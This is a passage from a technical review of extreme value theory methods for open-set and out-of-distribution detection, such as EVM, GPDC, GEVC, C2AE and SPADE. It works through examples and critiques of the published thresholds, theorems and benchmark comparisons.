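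The EVM package on PyPI has an experimental option that also uses probabilities computed between points of the same class. Distances within a class show how far its members normally lie from one another, information the original model lacks. Two years after the critique, Koch and colleagues kept the Weibull that starts at zero and the threshold δ.

### Why the shape depends on the dimension

Vignotto and Engelke's alternative starts from the new input x₀ and measures its distances to the training points, whatever their class. Let f be the density of known inputs in a space of p features, and let D be the distance from x₀ to a random known input. If f is continuous and positive around x₀, it is nearly constant within a small enough ball. The probability of landing in a ball of radius r is then about the density times the ball's volume,

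$$P(D < r) \approx f(x_0)\,V_p\,r^p,$$

where V_p is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions. Dividing by the same expression for a larger radius u gives

$$P(D < r \mid D < u) \approx \left(\frac{r}{u}\right)^p.$$

This is the probability that the negated distance −D exceeds −r, given that it exceeds −u. It has exactly the form of a GPD whose endpoint is zero. Near a finite endpoint, a GPD's tail probability is proportional to the distance to that endpoint raised to the power −1/ξ. Here that power is p, so ξ = −1/p, and the scale is u/p.

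Halving the radius of a ball around x₀ leaves a quarter of its points inside in two dimensions, but only one in 65,536 in 16 dimensions. The density at x₀ determines how many points lie nearby but does not affect the shape.

This result also shows how much the EVM loses by fitting a Weibull. If the endpoint is zero, as the EVM assumes, the half-distances follow the power law above. With many of them, maximum likelihood then gives a Weibull shape of about 1.62p instead of p, where the factor 1.62 is the golden ratio. At the largest fitted half-distance, the inclusion probability is still 7%, whereas a GPD would give zero. Adjusting δ can correct most of this difference. The value used in the hardest letter test, δ = 0.07, therefore puts the boundary at about half the distance to the 75th closest point from another class, so the tail size implicitly sets a threshold, as it does in OpenMax.

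Rudd and colleagues tried fixing the Weibull shape at 1 or 2 on the letter data to avoid the fitting step, and got very poor results. A shape of 2 would suit distances in about two dimensions, but the letters have 16 features.

### The GPD classifier

The GPDC turns the result about ξ into a test of whether x₀ could belong to the known data. Sort the distances from x₀ to the n training points as D₍₁₎ ≤ D₍₂₎ ≤ … and compute

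$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{D_{(i)}}{D_{(k+1)}}.$$

This formula is the negative of the Hill estimate for the inverse distances 1/D, which have a heavy tail when D can come close to zero. *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (Vignotto and Engelke, 2018), the preprint of the journal paper, derives the same formula from the GPD. When the endpoint is fixed at zero, the shape ξ determines the scale, and the average logarithm is the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ.

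If x₀ lies inside the region of the known data, pξ̂ is close to −1, with a standard error of about 1/√k. If there is a gap between x₀ and all known data, the closest distances are nearly equal, every logarithm is close to zero, and so is pξ̂. For instance, take k = 3 in two dimensions:

| Four smallest distances | pξ̂ |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | −0.77 |
| 9.5, 9.7, 9.9, 10.0 | −0.06 |

The differences between the distances are the same in both rows, but the distances in the second row start after a gap. The GPDC thus treats a zero endpoint as a hypothesis to test, while the EVM assumes it.

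Passing this test is not enough, because an input can lie inside the region of known data but at a point where they are very rare. The GPDC therefore also estimates the density. The whole procedure for a new input is:

1. Compute the distances to the training points.
2. Estimate ξ̂ from the k smallest, using the next one as the level.
3. Flag the input as unknown if pξ̂ is above a threshold s (the support test).
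4. Estimate the radius of the ball around x₀ that contains a share 1/n of the known distribution. The fitted GPD gives this radius as D₍ₖ₊₁₎k^ξ̂.
5. Flag the input as unknown if the radius is above a threshold t (the density test).

Vignotto and Engelke set both thresholds with a jackknife. They treat each training point in turn as a new input and use the other points to compute its pξ̂ and its radius. For a total false-alarm rate of α, they set each threshold so that a share α/2 of the training points exceed it. With α = 5%, each test flags 2.5% of the training points, so the two together flag at most 5%.

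The GPDC therefore sets its thresholds by counting. It uses extreme value theory to choose the two quantities it computes for each input, but it does not use a fitted tail to extend the thresholds beyond the training data.

The density radius is a smoothed version of a familiar score, the nearest-neighbour distance, which Sun and colleagues use without a tail model. In the first row of the table, the radius is 0.66, between the two smallest distances, and in the second row it is 9.67.

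The GPDC pools all known classes into one. This gives isolated classes no advantage, but it also applies the same thresholds to compact and spread-out classes. As a result, the GPDC raises more false alarms on inputs from spread-out classes and more easily accepts unknown inputs near compact ones. The distances also depend on the units of the features. *Package 'evtclass'* (Vignotto, 2018) warns users that the software does not rescale the data, so a feature with a large numerical range can dominate the distances.

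### The GEV classifier

The GEVC takes the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour and negates it. The result is the largest of the point's n − 1 negated distances to the other training points, so it is a block maximum, unlike the distances that OpenMax and the EVM fit.

The GEVC fits one reversed Weibull distribution to all the negated nearest-neighbour distances. Its endpoint is fixed at zero, so only a scale c and a power a remain to estimate. If the nearest training point is at a distance d₀ from a new input, the fitted probability that a known input would be at least this far from its nearest neighbour is

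$$\exp\left\{-\left(\frac{d_0}{c}\right)^a\right\}.$$

The GEVC flags the input if this probability is below α. It needs neither a tail size nor a separate threshold search.

Vignotto and Engelke call the method heuristic for two reasons. First, the maxima depend on each other, since two points that are each other's nearest neighbours contribute the same distance twice. Second, the maxima come from distances around different points, while the limit theorem applies to distances from one fixed point. Nearest-neighbour distances are typically larger where the data are sparse, so the fit mixes many Weibull distributions with different scales.

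The different centres remain a problem even with unlimited data. Suppose known inputs follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions. At a fixed point x, the nearest-neighbour distance exceeds d with probability exp{−nπf(x)d²}, which is a Weibull with power 2. Averaging over all points gives

$$\frac{1 - e^{-y}}{y}, \qquad y = \frac{nd^2}{2}.$$

For large distances this falls only like 1/y, because points on the outskirts often lie far from their neighbours. The best single Weibull fitted by maximum likelihood has a power of about 1.09 and falls much faster. The table shows the effect on the false-alarm rate with a very large training set.

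| Intended false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the GEVC is slightly too cautious, but at 0.1% it raises eight times as many false alarms as intended. Designers have the most reason to use the fitted curve at such low rates, because at 5% they could set the threshold by counting training distances. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses this simpler counting method, with the distance to a chosen nearest neighbour as the score.

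The GEVC's probability falls steadily as the nearest-neighbour distance grows, so the fit has no effect on how it ranks inputs. Its AUROC is therefore the same as that of the raw distance.

### The detectors compared

Vignotto and Engelke compared the three detectors on data simulated to expose the EVM's bias toward isolated classes. They drew 600 training points from three two-dimensional normal distributions. The 800 test points also included a fourth class, which was clearly separate from the three known classes but closer to one of them than the other two were. The EVM and the GPDC both used k = 20, and the results were stable for other values of k.

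A second experiment used medical data with 21 features per patient. Healthy people were the known inputs, and people with hypothyroidism, a thyroid disease, were the unknown ones. The test set contained 250 of each, and the other 6,416 healthy people were the training data. The EVM needs at least two known classes, so Vignotto and Engelke included two standard methods instead. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the known data, and an isolation forest scores inputs by how few random splits separate them from the rest. The table gives AUROC.

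| | EVM | GPDC | GEVC | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 0.853 | 0.997 | 0.999 | – | – |
| Thyroid data | – | 0.931 | 0.897 | 0.912 | 0.760 |

The simulation confirms the EVM's weakness but does not show how often it matters, because the example was built to trigger it. The plain nearest-neighbour distance would also score 0.999 on these data, because it ranks inputs exactly as the GEVC does.

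For the thyroid data, Vignotto and Engelke tried five values of k for the GPDC, from 0.25% to 10% of the distances, and reported the one with the best curve on the test set. They also used the best settings for the one-class SVM. The GEVC had nothing to tune, so the comparison favored the other two methods. With 250 people in each group, the top three figures each have a standard error of between 1 and 1.5 percentage points, so the GPDC's lead over the SVM could easily be chance. All three methods clearly beat the isolation forest.

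The letter test was the only one on real data that included the EVM. Vignotto and Engelke followed Rudd and colleagues' procedure, with 15 known letters, up to 11 unknown ones and 20 repetitions. They used k = 75 for the EVM and k = 22 for the GPDC. They scored the detection of unknown letters with an F-measure, which balances the share of flagged inputs that are unknown against the share of unknown inputs that are flagged. The GPDC scored highest, the GEVC was competitive with the other methods, and all three extreme-value detectors beat the one-class SVM and the isolation forest. However, every method used the formula for δ that requires the number of test classes, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the GPDC and the GEVC control false alarms.

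Neither real dataset satisfies the conditions for ξ = −1/p. The letter features are whole numbers from 0 to 15, and 15 of the 21 thyroid features are binary, so neither dataset has a continuous density. A thyroid patient's closest neighbours will usually share the same binary values and differ in at most six features. The shape ξ should then be about −1/6 or more negative, so pξ should be about −3.5 or below. Since the GPDC still did well, its performance cannot depend on pξ̂ being close to −1.

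### What changes in a deep latent space

The comparisons used between 2 and 21 features, whereas a deep network may produce hundreds or thousands. Vignotto and Engelke left features from convolutional networks to future work. In their 2026 review, Engelke and colleagues restate the −1/p result and cite no test of the GPDC on such features. They note that close distances depend on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally and can be much smaller than the number of features. A sheet of paper curled up in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although describing a position in the room takes three numbers.

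If known inputs have intrinsic dimension d, the number of training points within a small radius r grows like r^d, so the shape parameter ξ is −1/d. With p = 512 features and d = 20, pξ is −512/20 = −25.6, far from the theoretical −1.

A support test with a theoretical threshold would then miss almost all unknown inputs. With k = 22 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the theoretical threshold s is about −0.65. Suppose an unknown input lies off a flat 20-dimensional sheet of known data. For its pξ̂ to reach −0.65, its distance from the sheet would typically have to be about six times the distance between the point directly below it on the sheet and that point's 23rd neighbour.

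The jackknife corrects this by comparing each new pξ̂ with those of the training points, which are also around −25.6. The factor p multiplies both, so it no longer matters. If all known data have intrinsic dimension 20 and the support test is allowed to flag 2.5% of them, the threshold moves to about −15. An unknown input would then typically cross it at about 0.8 times the distance to the 23rd neighbour, instead of six times that distance.

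The jackknife does not help when the intrinsic dimension differs between classes, because all classes share one threshold. Suppose half of the known inputs come from a class with dimension 10 and half from a class with dimension 40, so their values of ξ are −0.1 and −0.025. The highest 2.5% of the estimates will come almost entirely from the second class, which puts the threshold for ξ̂ at about −0.016. A threshold for the first class alone would be about −0.058. Many unknown inputs near the first class would therefore pass the support test, although the density test might still catch them.

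The jackknife thresholds will also be too strict if the network places its training points closer together than it places new inputs from the same classes. Applying the two tests to known inputs held back from training would avoid this problem.

High dimension also makes distances more alike, an effect called distance concentration. For k = 22, the theory gives the following typical ratios between the distance to the nearest neighbour and the distance to the 23rd:

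| Intrinsic dimension | Nearest distance as a share of the 23rd |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 512 | 99% |

The support test classes an input as unknown when the distances to its nearest neighbours are nearly equal. In many dimensions, these distances are nearly equal for known inputs too, so ξ̂ is close to zero for both. In theory the test can still separate them, because the standard error of ξ̂ shrinks along with ξ. However, this requires the density to be almost constant out to the 23rd neighbour, and in 20 dimensions, halving the distance to that neighbour requires about a million times as much data. With training sets of realistic size, the ball that reaches the 23rd neighbour is so large that the density may vary widely inside it. The jackknife cancels the resulting bias only if the bias is similar for all known inputs.

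The density test is affected less because it depends mainly on the size of the distances. With ξ̂ = −0.05 and k = 22, its radius is 0.86 times the distance to the 23rd neighbour. In a deep latent space, the GPDC may therefore behave much like a nearest-neighbour detector that also allots half of its permitted false alarms to the support test.

The expected shape also depends on the distance used. For feature vectors of length 1, the cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so the number of points within a small cosine distance c grows like c^{d/2}, and ξ becomes −2/d. For d = 20, ξ is −0.1 instead of −0.05. A jackknife that uses the same distance accounts for this change automatically.

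Atienza and colleagues applied a related idea to deep features in SPADE, which fits a GPD to neighbour distances within each class. Günther and colleagues tested the EVM itself on deep features in a face-recognition study. The system had to recognise 602 people from three photographs each and reject about 4,000 previously unseen people, using 4,096 features from a network trained on faces. The study used cosine distance and k = 500, about 17% of the available neighbours from other identities.

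The EVM correctly identified about 60% of the photographs of known people at a threshold that let through 1% of the unseen people. It did better than a threshold on raw cosine similarity at almost every setting. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate the known people, did worse than the EVM at strict thresholds and better at loose ones. Günther and colleagues chose the EVM's settings on the test data, but the results varied little between settings.

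Unlike raw cosine similarity, the EVM gives each known person a separate distance scale, and this alone could explain much of its advantage. Z-normalisation does the same more simply, using the mean and standard deviation of each person's similarities to other people. Günther and colleagues left a comparison with Z-normalisation to future work, so their experiment does not show whether the Weibull model was necessary.

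## Threshold models on neighbour distances and reconstruction errors

Reconstruction errors, like distances between images, have no natural blocks. Most detectors that fit a tail to reconstruction errors have used peaks over threshold. SPADE also uses peaks over threshold for nearest-neighbour distances, although its theory uses the GEV.

### Rebuilding an image from training images

Zhang and Patel (2017), in *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition*, started from a face-recognition method that needs no neural network. It writes a new image y as a weighted sum of training images, giving weight to as few of them as possible. If Y_k holds the training images of class k and x_k their weights, the reconstruction error for that class is

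$$r_k = \lVert y - Y_k x_k \rVert.$$

The prediction is the class with the smallest error. For an image of a known class, nearly all the weight falls on that class, so its error (the matched error) is close to zero and the others are large. For an unknown image, the weight spreads over many classes. If there are ten classes and y has length 1, a known image has a matched error near 0, and its other nine errors add up to about 9. If the ten classes each supply an equal and mutually perpendicular part of an unknown image, every error is √0.9 ≈ 0.95, and nine of them add up to about 8.5. Unknown images therefore have a higher matched error and a lower sum of non-matched errors than known images. For each class, Zhang and Patel negated the sums, then fitted one GPD to the largest matched errors and another to the negated values of the smallest sums.

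They gave two reasons for avoiding the GEV. The first was that it requires choosing among the three limit types from prior knowledge, which is wrong because a GEV fit estimates ξ from the data, just as a GPD fit does. The second was that it requires dividing the data into parts to obtain maxima. This objection is sound, since any division of training images is arbitrary.

To collect errors for the fit, they repeatedly set aside a random 20% of each class and rebuilt those images from the remaining 80%, because an image rebuilt from a set that contains it has near-zero error. But the repetitions reuse the same images, so the errors are not independent, and in two of the experiments each class had only 50 training images.

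A new image gets the score S = G_m + wG_nm, where G_m and G_nm are the two fitted cumulative probabilities and w is at most 1/3. The weight w depends on the number of classes in the test, which is unknown in deployment. The method rejects the image if S exceeds a threshold, which Zhang and Patel set by experiment. For handwritten digits, they fitted the top 14% of errors and used a threshold of 0.006(1 + w). If G_m applies to the excess over the level u, as the theory requires, almost any matched error above u would lead to rejection. The method would then reject at least about 14% of known digits, and the tail size would largely determine which images are rejected, while the fitted curve would hardly matter. On one collection of object photographs, with a tail of 39% and a threshold of 0.05(1 + w), it would reject more than a third of the known images.

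The method had the best accuracy and F-measure on faces, digits and two object collections, ahead of a Weibull-calibrated support vector machine and a plain threshold on the reconstruction error. On faces, results got much worse without the non-matched errors, so the advantage over the plain threshold may come from those errors rather than the GPD.

### C2AE: a decoder that needs the right label

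Oza and Patel (2019), in *C2AE*, brought this kind of tail model into deep networks. Their class-conditioned autoencoder works as follows:

1. An encoder and a classifier learn the known classes in the usual way, and the encoder then stays fixed.
2. A decoder learns to produce images from the encoder's features z and a label l. Two small networks turn the label into a scale γ_l and a shift β_l, and the decoder receives γ_l ⊙ z + β_l, where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. With the correct label, the decoder has to reproduce the input. With a wrong label, it has to produce an image from another class.
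3. Each training image yields a match error, from its correct label, and a non-match error, from one random wrong label.
4. For a new input, the decoder runs once with every known label. If the smallest error is below a threshold τ, the system outputs the classifier's prediction, and otherwise it rejects the input.

No label is correct for an unknown input, so every reconstruction should be poor. During training, the non-match errors stand in for the errors that unknown inputs would produce.

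Oza and Patel fitted a GPD to the largest match errors and another to the negated smallest non-match errors, choosing each level from the mean excess. They then looked for the τ that minimises the overall error probability. If p_u is the share of inputs that are unknown, this is

$$(1-p_u)\,P(r_{\text{match}} > \tau) + p_u\,P(r_{\text{non-match}} < \tau).$$

Their paper prints the second inequality in reverse, which would count correct rejections as errors, and omits two minus signs from its GPD formula. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.

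Oza and Patel also set the threshold incorrectly. They use the GPD probabilities, which apply only to errors already in the tail, without multiplying them by the share of errors in each tail. Suppose the match tail contains 10% of the match errors and the non-match tail contains 5% of the non-match errors. With p_u = 0.5, leaving out these shares gives the threshold that would be right if two thirds of all inputs were unknown.

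The second problem is that the non-match model describes the error for one random wrong label, but the test uses the smallest error over all labels. Suppose there are 12 known classes, and each of an unknown input's 12 errors independently falls below τ with probability 2%. The smallest error then falls below τ with probability 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. A model of the smallest error per image, which is a block minimum, would have matched the test.

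C2AE's scores separated known from unknown inputs far better than those of earlier methods on object photographs. Oza and Patel took the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper. The table gives AUROC.

| Known and unknown classes | Softmax | OpenMax | C2AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 6 known and 4 unknown | 97.8% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| SVHN house numbers, 6 and 4 | 88.6% | 89.4% | 92.2% |
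| CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | 67.7% | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| 4 from CIFAR-10, 50 from CIFAR-100 | 80.5% | 79.6% | 93.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 20 and 180 | 57.7% | 57.6% | 74.8% |

None of this improvement comes from the GPD, because the ranking uses the raw reconstruction error. A separate test on photographs of faces, with 12 people known and up to 5,705 unknown, did use the GPD. Replacing a threshold estimated from the raw errors with the GPD threshold raised the F-measure. Oza and Patel do not explain how they set the raw-error threshold, so the size of the benefit depends on an unspecified baseline. Setting p_u from the number of unknown classes improved the result only marginally, and that number would again be unavailable in practice.

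C2AE needs one decoder run per class, which would mean 1,000 runs per image on ImageNet. *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020) points out that C2AE also doesn't catch cases where the classifier mistakes one known class for another. The true label still gives a low error, so C2AE accepts the input and outputs the wrong class. The paper's adapted version raises an alarm in such cases and trains the decoder to produce silence when the label is wrong.

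### How SPADE works

SPADE, which Atienza and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, applies peaks over threshold to distances in latent space. Whereas the GPDC estimates a tail around each new input, SPADE fits its tails once, from the training images:

1. Rescale the features of every training image to length one.
2. For each image of class c, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour within class c.
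3. Keep the distances above a level t and fit a GPD to them by maximum likelihood. This gives one curve Ĝ_c per class.
4. For a new input, find the distance z_c to its k-th nearest neighbour in each class c.

The unfamiliarity score is the smallest value of Ĝ_c(z_c) over all classes, so an input scores high only if it is far from every class. The abstaining classifier uses only the class that the network predicts, and gives no answer if Ĝ_c(z_c) for that class exceeds 1 − τ. At the same τ, it rejects every input that thresholding the score would reject, as well as inputs that are far from the predicted class but close to another.

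The separate curves avoid a weakness of the GPDC, which applies the same thresholds to compact and spread-out classes.

Atienza and colleagues define G_c as the GEV limit for the maxima of these distances and call their fitted curves GEV models throughout, but they fit a GPD. They explain that block fitting is sensitive to the number of blocks and the block size, though they report no experiment on this, and add in an appendix that block maxima are inefficient when data have no natural blocks. The GPD also suits the task better, because SPADE evaluates one input at a time.

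### The missing tail share

The fitted GPD, Ĝ_c(z), gives the probability that a known input's distance is below z, given that it exceeds t. (The paper's formula is this cumulative probability, but its label describes the opposite event.) The false-alarm rate for a class is φ(1 − Ĝ_c(z)), where φ is the share of the class's distances above t, but SPADE's equations omit φ, as OpenMax does. If t is the 90th percentile and τ is 5%, the abstaining classifier rejects about 0.5% of known inputs. Rejecting 5% would require τ = 50%, and the false-alarm rate cannot exceed 10% at any τ.

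The share also affects comparisons between classes. The paper's text gives each class its own level, which could keep φ the same for every class, but the printed algorithm uses a single t for all of them. A spread-out class might then have 20% of its distances above t and a compact class 2%. Suppose an input has Ĝ = 0.9 for the spread-out class and 0.5 for the compact one. SPADE takes the minimum, 0.5, so it treats the input as more typical of the compact class. With the shares included, 2% of the spread-out class lie at least this far out (0.2 × 0.1), compared with 1% of the compact class (0.02 × 0.5), so the input is more typical of the spread-out class.

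Atienza and colleagues also write that SPADE rejects inputs from outside the training distribution with probability 1 − τ. No choice of τ can ensure this, because Ĝ_c describes only known inputs.

### The guarantee against adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. According to a theorem presented with SPADE, with high probability the method abstains on such an input unless the alteration is at least a certain size.

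Suppose an attacker changes a training image x* of class c into an input x that the network assigns to class c′. Let ε be the size of the change, ‖x − x*‖. The theorem assumes that the features h cannot change faster than K times the input, so that ‖h(x) − h(x*)‖ ≤ Kε. Such a K is called a Lipschitz constant. Let a be the distance at which the classifier abstains for class c′. Let b be the distance that a random image of class c and a random image of class c′ exceed with probability 1 − τ. The claim is that, with probability at least 1 − τ, either the classifier abstains or

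$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{b - a}{K}.$$

The proof has three steps. Let x′ be the k-th nearest training image of class c′ to x.

1. If h(x) is farther than a from h(x′), the classifier abstains.
2. Otherwise, the triangle inequality gives ‖h(x*) − h(x′)‖ ≤ Kε + a.
3. With probability 1 − τ, ‖h(x*) − h(x′)‖ is at least b. Combining this with step 2 gives the bound.

Step 1 holds if the abstention rule uses the k-th neighbour, although the paper's definition mentions the nearest one. K must also apply to the rescaled features. The preprint by Atienza and colleagues used the abstention distance of class c instead of c′, and the conference version corrects this. Step 2 always holds.

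Step 3 fails because b is defined for a random pair. The attacker chose where to put the altered input, and x′ is its k-th nearest neighbour, so the two are likely to be unusually close.

For example, suppose the only feature is the input itself, a single number, so that K = 1. Class c is spread evenly between 0 and 1, class c′ evenly between 1 and 2, and the network separates them at 1. With a very large training set, a is practically zero. A random pair with one point from each class is more than 0.316 apart with probability 95%, so by the theorem at most 5% of attacks with changes smaller than 0.316 succeed. But an attacker can move any class c input above 0.684 across the boundary with a change that small, and 31.6% of class c lies above 0.684.

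The theorem can be repaired by defining b through the distance from a random image of class c to its nearest training image of class c′. No image of class c′ is closer than that, so step 3 holds for any x′. In the example, b falls to 0.05, and exactly 5% of images are vulnerable to smaller changes. The text introducing the theorem describes a minimum distance between the classes, but the formula beneath it uses a random pair. Even the repaired theorem only protects a randomly chosen starting image, and an attacker who can choose the image will pick one near the boundary.

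Another theorem in the supplement covers an unknown input that someone alters to look known. Its proof does use the distance to the nearest known image and avoids the mistake. However, the theorem's bound depends on how far unknown inputs lie from known ones, which a designer cannot estimate without examples of unknown inputs.

The theorem also covers only tiny changes. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, Atienza and colleagues found values of K between about 14 and 16 around training images, and a bound of about 0.0017 for a representative image. Their main attacks had amplitudes of 0.001 to 0.004. If these amplitudes apply to every colour value, as is usual for the attack they used, even the weakest attack has a total size of 0.001 × √3,072 ≈ 0.055, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. That is about 30 times the bound, so the theorem would not cover any of these attacks.

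SPADE detected these attacks about as well as plain nearest-neighbour distance. Averaged over the four amplitudes, SPADE's AUROC was 86.1% on CIFAR-10 and 84.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.8% and 83.7% for nearest-neighbour distance. Both methods had to reject more than half of the unaltered images to catch 95% of the attacks.

### SPADE against plain nearest-neighbour distance

The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues uses the same rescaled features but ignores class labels and does not fit a tail distribution. Atienza and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet with a residual network. FPR95 here is the share of known images rejected when the threshold detects 95% of unknown ones.

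| Unknown images | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, neighbour | AUROC, SPADE | FPR95, neighbour | FPR95, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 72.53 | 62.80 | 61.91 | 84.08 | 85.27 |
| NINCO (near) | 80.66 | 79.30 | 77.99 | 58.92 | 61.04 |
| iNaturalist (far) | 87.78 | 84.62 | 85.26 | 42.39 | 44.84 |
| Textures (far) | 82.81 | 96.06 | 95.86 | 23.39 | 24.63 |
| OpenImages-O (far) | 85.21 | 86.38 | 85.79 | 44.24 | 46.33 |

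SPADE is slightly worse than the neighbour distance in nine of the ten comparisons. It does better only in AUROC on iNaturalist, where softmax confidence beats both.

Atienza and colleagues suggest that the plain distance balances bias and variance better. A parametric curve smooths the data, but each of SPADE's curves uses only one class and so has 10 to 100 times less data. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, each curve has closer to 1,000 times less.

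The smaller datasets fit this explanation only partly. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, SPADE was slightly ahead, with an AUROC of 90.9% against 90.7% for near unknowns and 93.4% against 93.1% for far ones. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, fewer than ImageNet, yet the two methods were again about equal (80.7% against 80.3% for near unknowns, 82.0% against 82.6% for far ones). The number of classes may also matter. SPADE takes the minimum over all its curves, so a single curve that scores an unknown input too low can let it through, and ImageNet has 1,000 curves where this could happen.

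The comparison also changes two things at once, because SPADE restricts the neighbours to one class and fits a tail. Testing the raw distance to the k-th neighbour in the closest class would have separated the two effects, but Atienza and colleagues did not do this. Applying the same increasing function to every distance cannot change AUROC, so the differences must come from treating classes separately.

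The choice of network affected AUROC much more than the tail model did. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and photographs of places as the unknown data, SPADE's AUROC was 72% with an older convolutional network (VGG), 91% with a residual network and nearly 100% with a vision transformer. SPADE also had its clearest lead over the neighbour distance with the transformer, scoring 77% against 70% when CIFAR-100 was the known data and CIFAR-10 the unknown data. In that test, softmax confidence reached 76% and Mahalanobis distance 78%.

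### Stability with less training data

The time needed to compute all the within-class distances grows with the square of the number of images, so Atienza and colleagues tested SPADE on random subsets of CIFAR-100. For one class, the fitted shape and scale changed little with subset size, but the location parameter fell as they kept more images, because neighbours are closer in a denser sample.

Detection was also stable, even with only about 1% of the images. The plain neighbour distance got much worse with such small subsets, particularly for near unknowns. This is the strongest experimental result in SPADE's favour, but it is poor evidence for the tail model. One percent of CIFAR-100 is 500 images, or about five per class. Five distances, of which only those above t are used, are too few to determine the shape of a tail. SPADE is more likely stable because it uses within-class neighbours.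 With five images per class, the plain method's k-th neighbour belongs to another class whenever k is larger than about five, and its distance is then a poor measure of how well the input fits any one class.

### Recent detectors with a GPD

Most recent work that fits a GPD to a deep network's scores monitors time series rather than classifying images. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) reports that peaks over threshold is among the most common ways to set the alarm threshold in that field, and that reconstruction is the most common source of the score. SPADE's fitting procedure also comes from this field. It follows a 2017 method by Siffer and colleagues, which, as Engelke and colleagues describe, fits a GPD to a stream of values and updates the threshold as new data arrive.

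*Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks* (Lozano-Paredes, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the messages that coordinate protective equipment in electrical substations. It trains one autoencoder on message counters and another on message timing, both using normal traffic from a working substation. A GPD fitted to each autoencoder's largest training errors sets its threshold. The test used attacks recorded in a laboratory substation.

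With 0.1-second windows, the counter model detected all 59 attack windows, but its false-alarm rate varied widely between recordings. At the same threshold, it flagged 6 of 95,395 normal windows in one recording and 195 of 31,984 in another, a rate almost 100 times higher. A GPD fitted to one substation's errors evidently did not guarantee the same false-alarm rate elsewhere. In the recording with suppressed messages, the timing model flagged only about 0.3% of normal windows, but attacks were so rare that just 4 of its 384 alarms were real.

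*DANTE* (2026), a system for studying disturbances in the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, compares learned descriptions of data segments from two detectors and fits a GPD to the similarities above the 90th percentile. With 36,941 exceedances, the estimate of ξ is −0.4785, with a standard error of 0.0044, and the fitted endpoint is 0.9876. But the similarities come from pairing every segment of one detector with every segment of the other, so each segment appears many times and the similarities are not independent. *DANTE* puts the effective sample size at about 608. If that figure applies to the exceedances, the standard error should be about eight times as large. Any method that fits a tail to distances between pairs of training points has the same problem.

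The score also limits which values of ξ make sense. Distances between features of length one have an upper limit, and so do reconstruction errors on images if both the input and output pixels are bounded. This rules out a positive ξ. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) uses the negative logarithm of the probability density as the score and proves that, under weak conditions on its tail, the excesses approach a GPD with ξ zero or positive. For normally distributed data, this score grows with the squared distance from the mean, and its tail has ξ = 0. With this score, a clearly negative fitted ξ would suggest that the threshold is too low or the sample too small.

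For some scores, no threshold can catch the anomaly without false alarms. *FourStat* (Hadian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on 311 time series with one anomaly each. With the best version, at least one threshold would catch the anomaly without false alarms in 195 to 197 series, depending on the random seed. In the other 114 to 116, no threshold could have done so, whether it came from a GPD, a GEV or a direct search.

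## Whether a tail model ranks unknown inputs better

Passing one score through one fitted distribution cannot improve the ranking. Let G be the fitted cumulative distribution function, and suppose that it is strictly increasing over the range of the scores. Then for any two numbers s and t,

$$G(s) > G(t) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad s > t.$$

AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it stays the same. So does FPR95, because a threshold of G(t) on the probabilities flags the same inputs as a threshold of t on the scores. This holds for both a GEV and a GPD, however well either one fits.

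This example reuses the GEV with ξ = −0.2, μ = 10 and σ = 2, and its matching GPD above u = 12. Three known inputs score 13, 14 and 17, and two unknown inputs score 15 and 19.

| Input | Score | GEV probability | GPD probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 13 | 0.845 | 0.487 |
| Known | 14 | 0.925 | 0.763 |
| Unknown | 15 | 0.969 | 0.905 |
| Known | 17 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Unknown | 19 | 0.99999 | 0.99997 |

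The unknown input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83% for the raw scores, the GEV and the GPD.

### Ties at both ends

A fitted tail is not strictly increasing everywhere. A GPD gives every score below u a probability of zero, so in the example it ranks scores of 8 and 11 equally, while the GEV gives them probabilities of 0.08 and 0.55.

These ties can be costly. Let φ be the share of known inputs above u, β the share of unknown inputs above u, and A the AUROC among the inputs below u. Ties count half, so AUROC falls by

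$$(1-\varphi)(1-\beta)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With φ = 5%, β = 60% and A = 80%, the loss is about 11 percentage points. If unknown inputs are the positive class, FPR95 rises to 100%, because the detector can only catch 95% of them by flagging every input. The effect is largest for near unknowns, since more of them score below u.

The simplest remedy is to rank inputs by the raw score and use the GPD only to set the threshold. Another is to give a score s below u a probability equal to the share of known scores at or below s, and a score above u the probability 1 − φ(1 − G(s)).

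Atienza and colleagues define the SPADE score as zero for any input that lies within the level t of at least one class, so the score cannot rank these inputs against each other. SPADE's published AUROC is nevertheless close to that of the plain neighbour distance, so either t was low or the software orders these inputs in some other way.

When ξ is negative, ties also occur among the highest scores. Both models in the example have their endpoint at 20, so scores of 21 and 25 each get a probability of 1. AUROC compares only known inputs with unknown ones, so these ties affect it only if known inputs also pass the endpoint. Even if 1% of known inputs and half of unknown inputs do, AUROC falls by at most 0.25 percentage points. The ties are a bigger problem at strict thresholds, because the detector can no longer achieve any false-alarm rate between zero and 1%.

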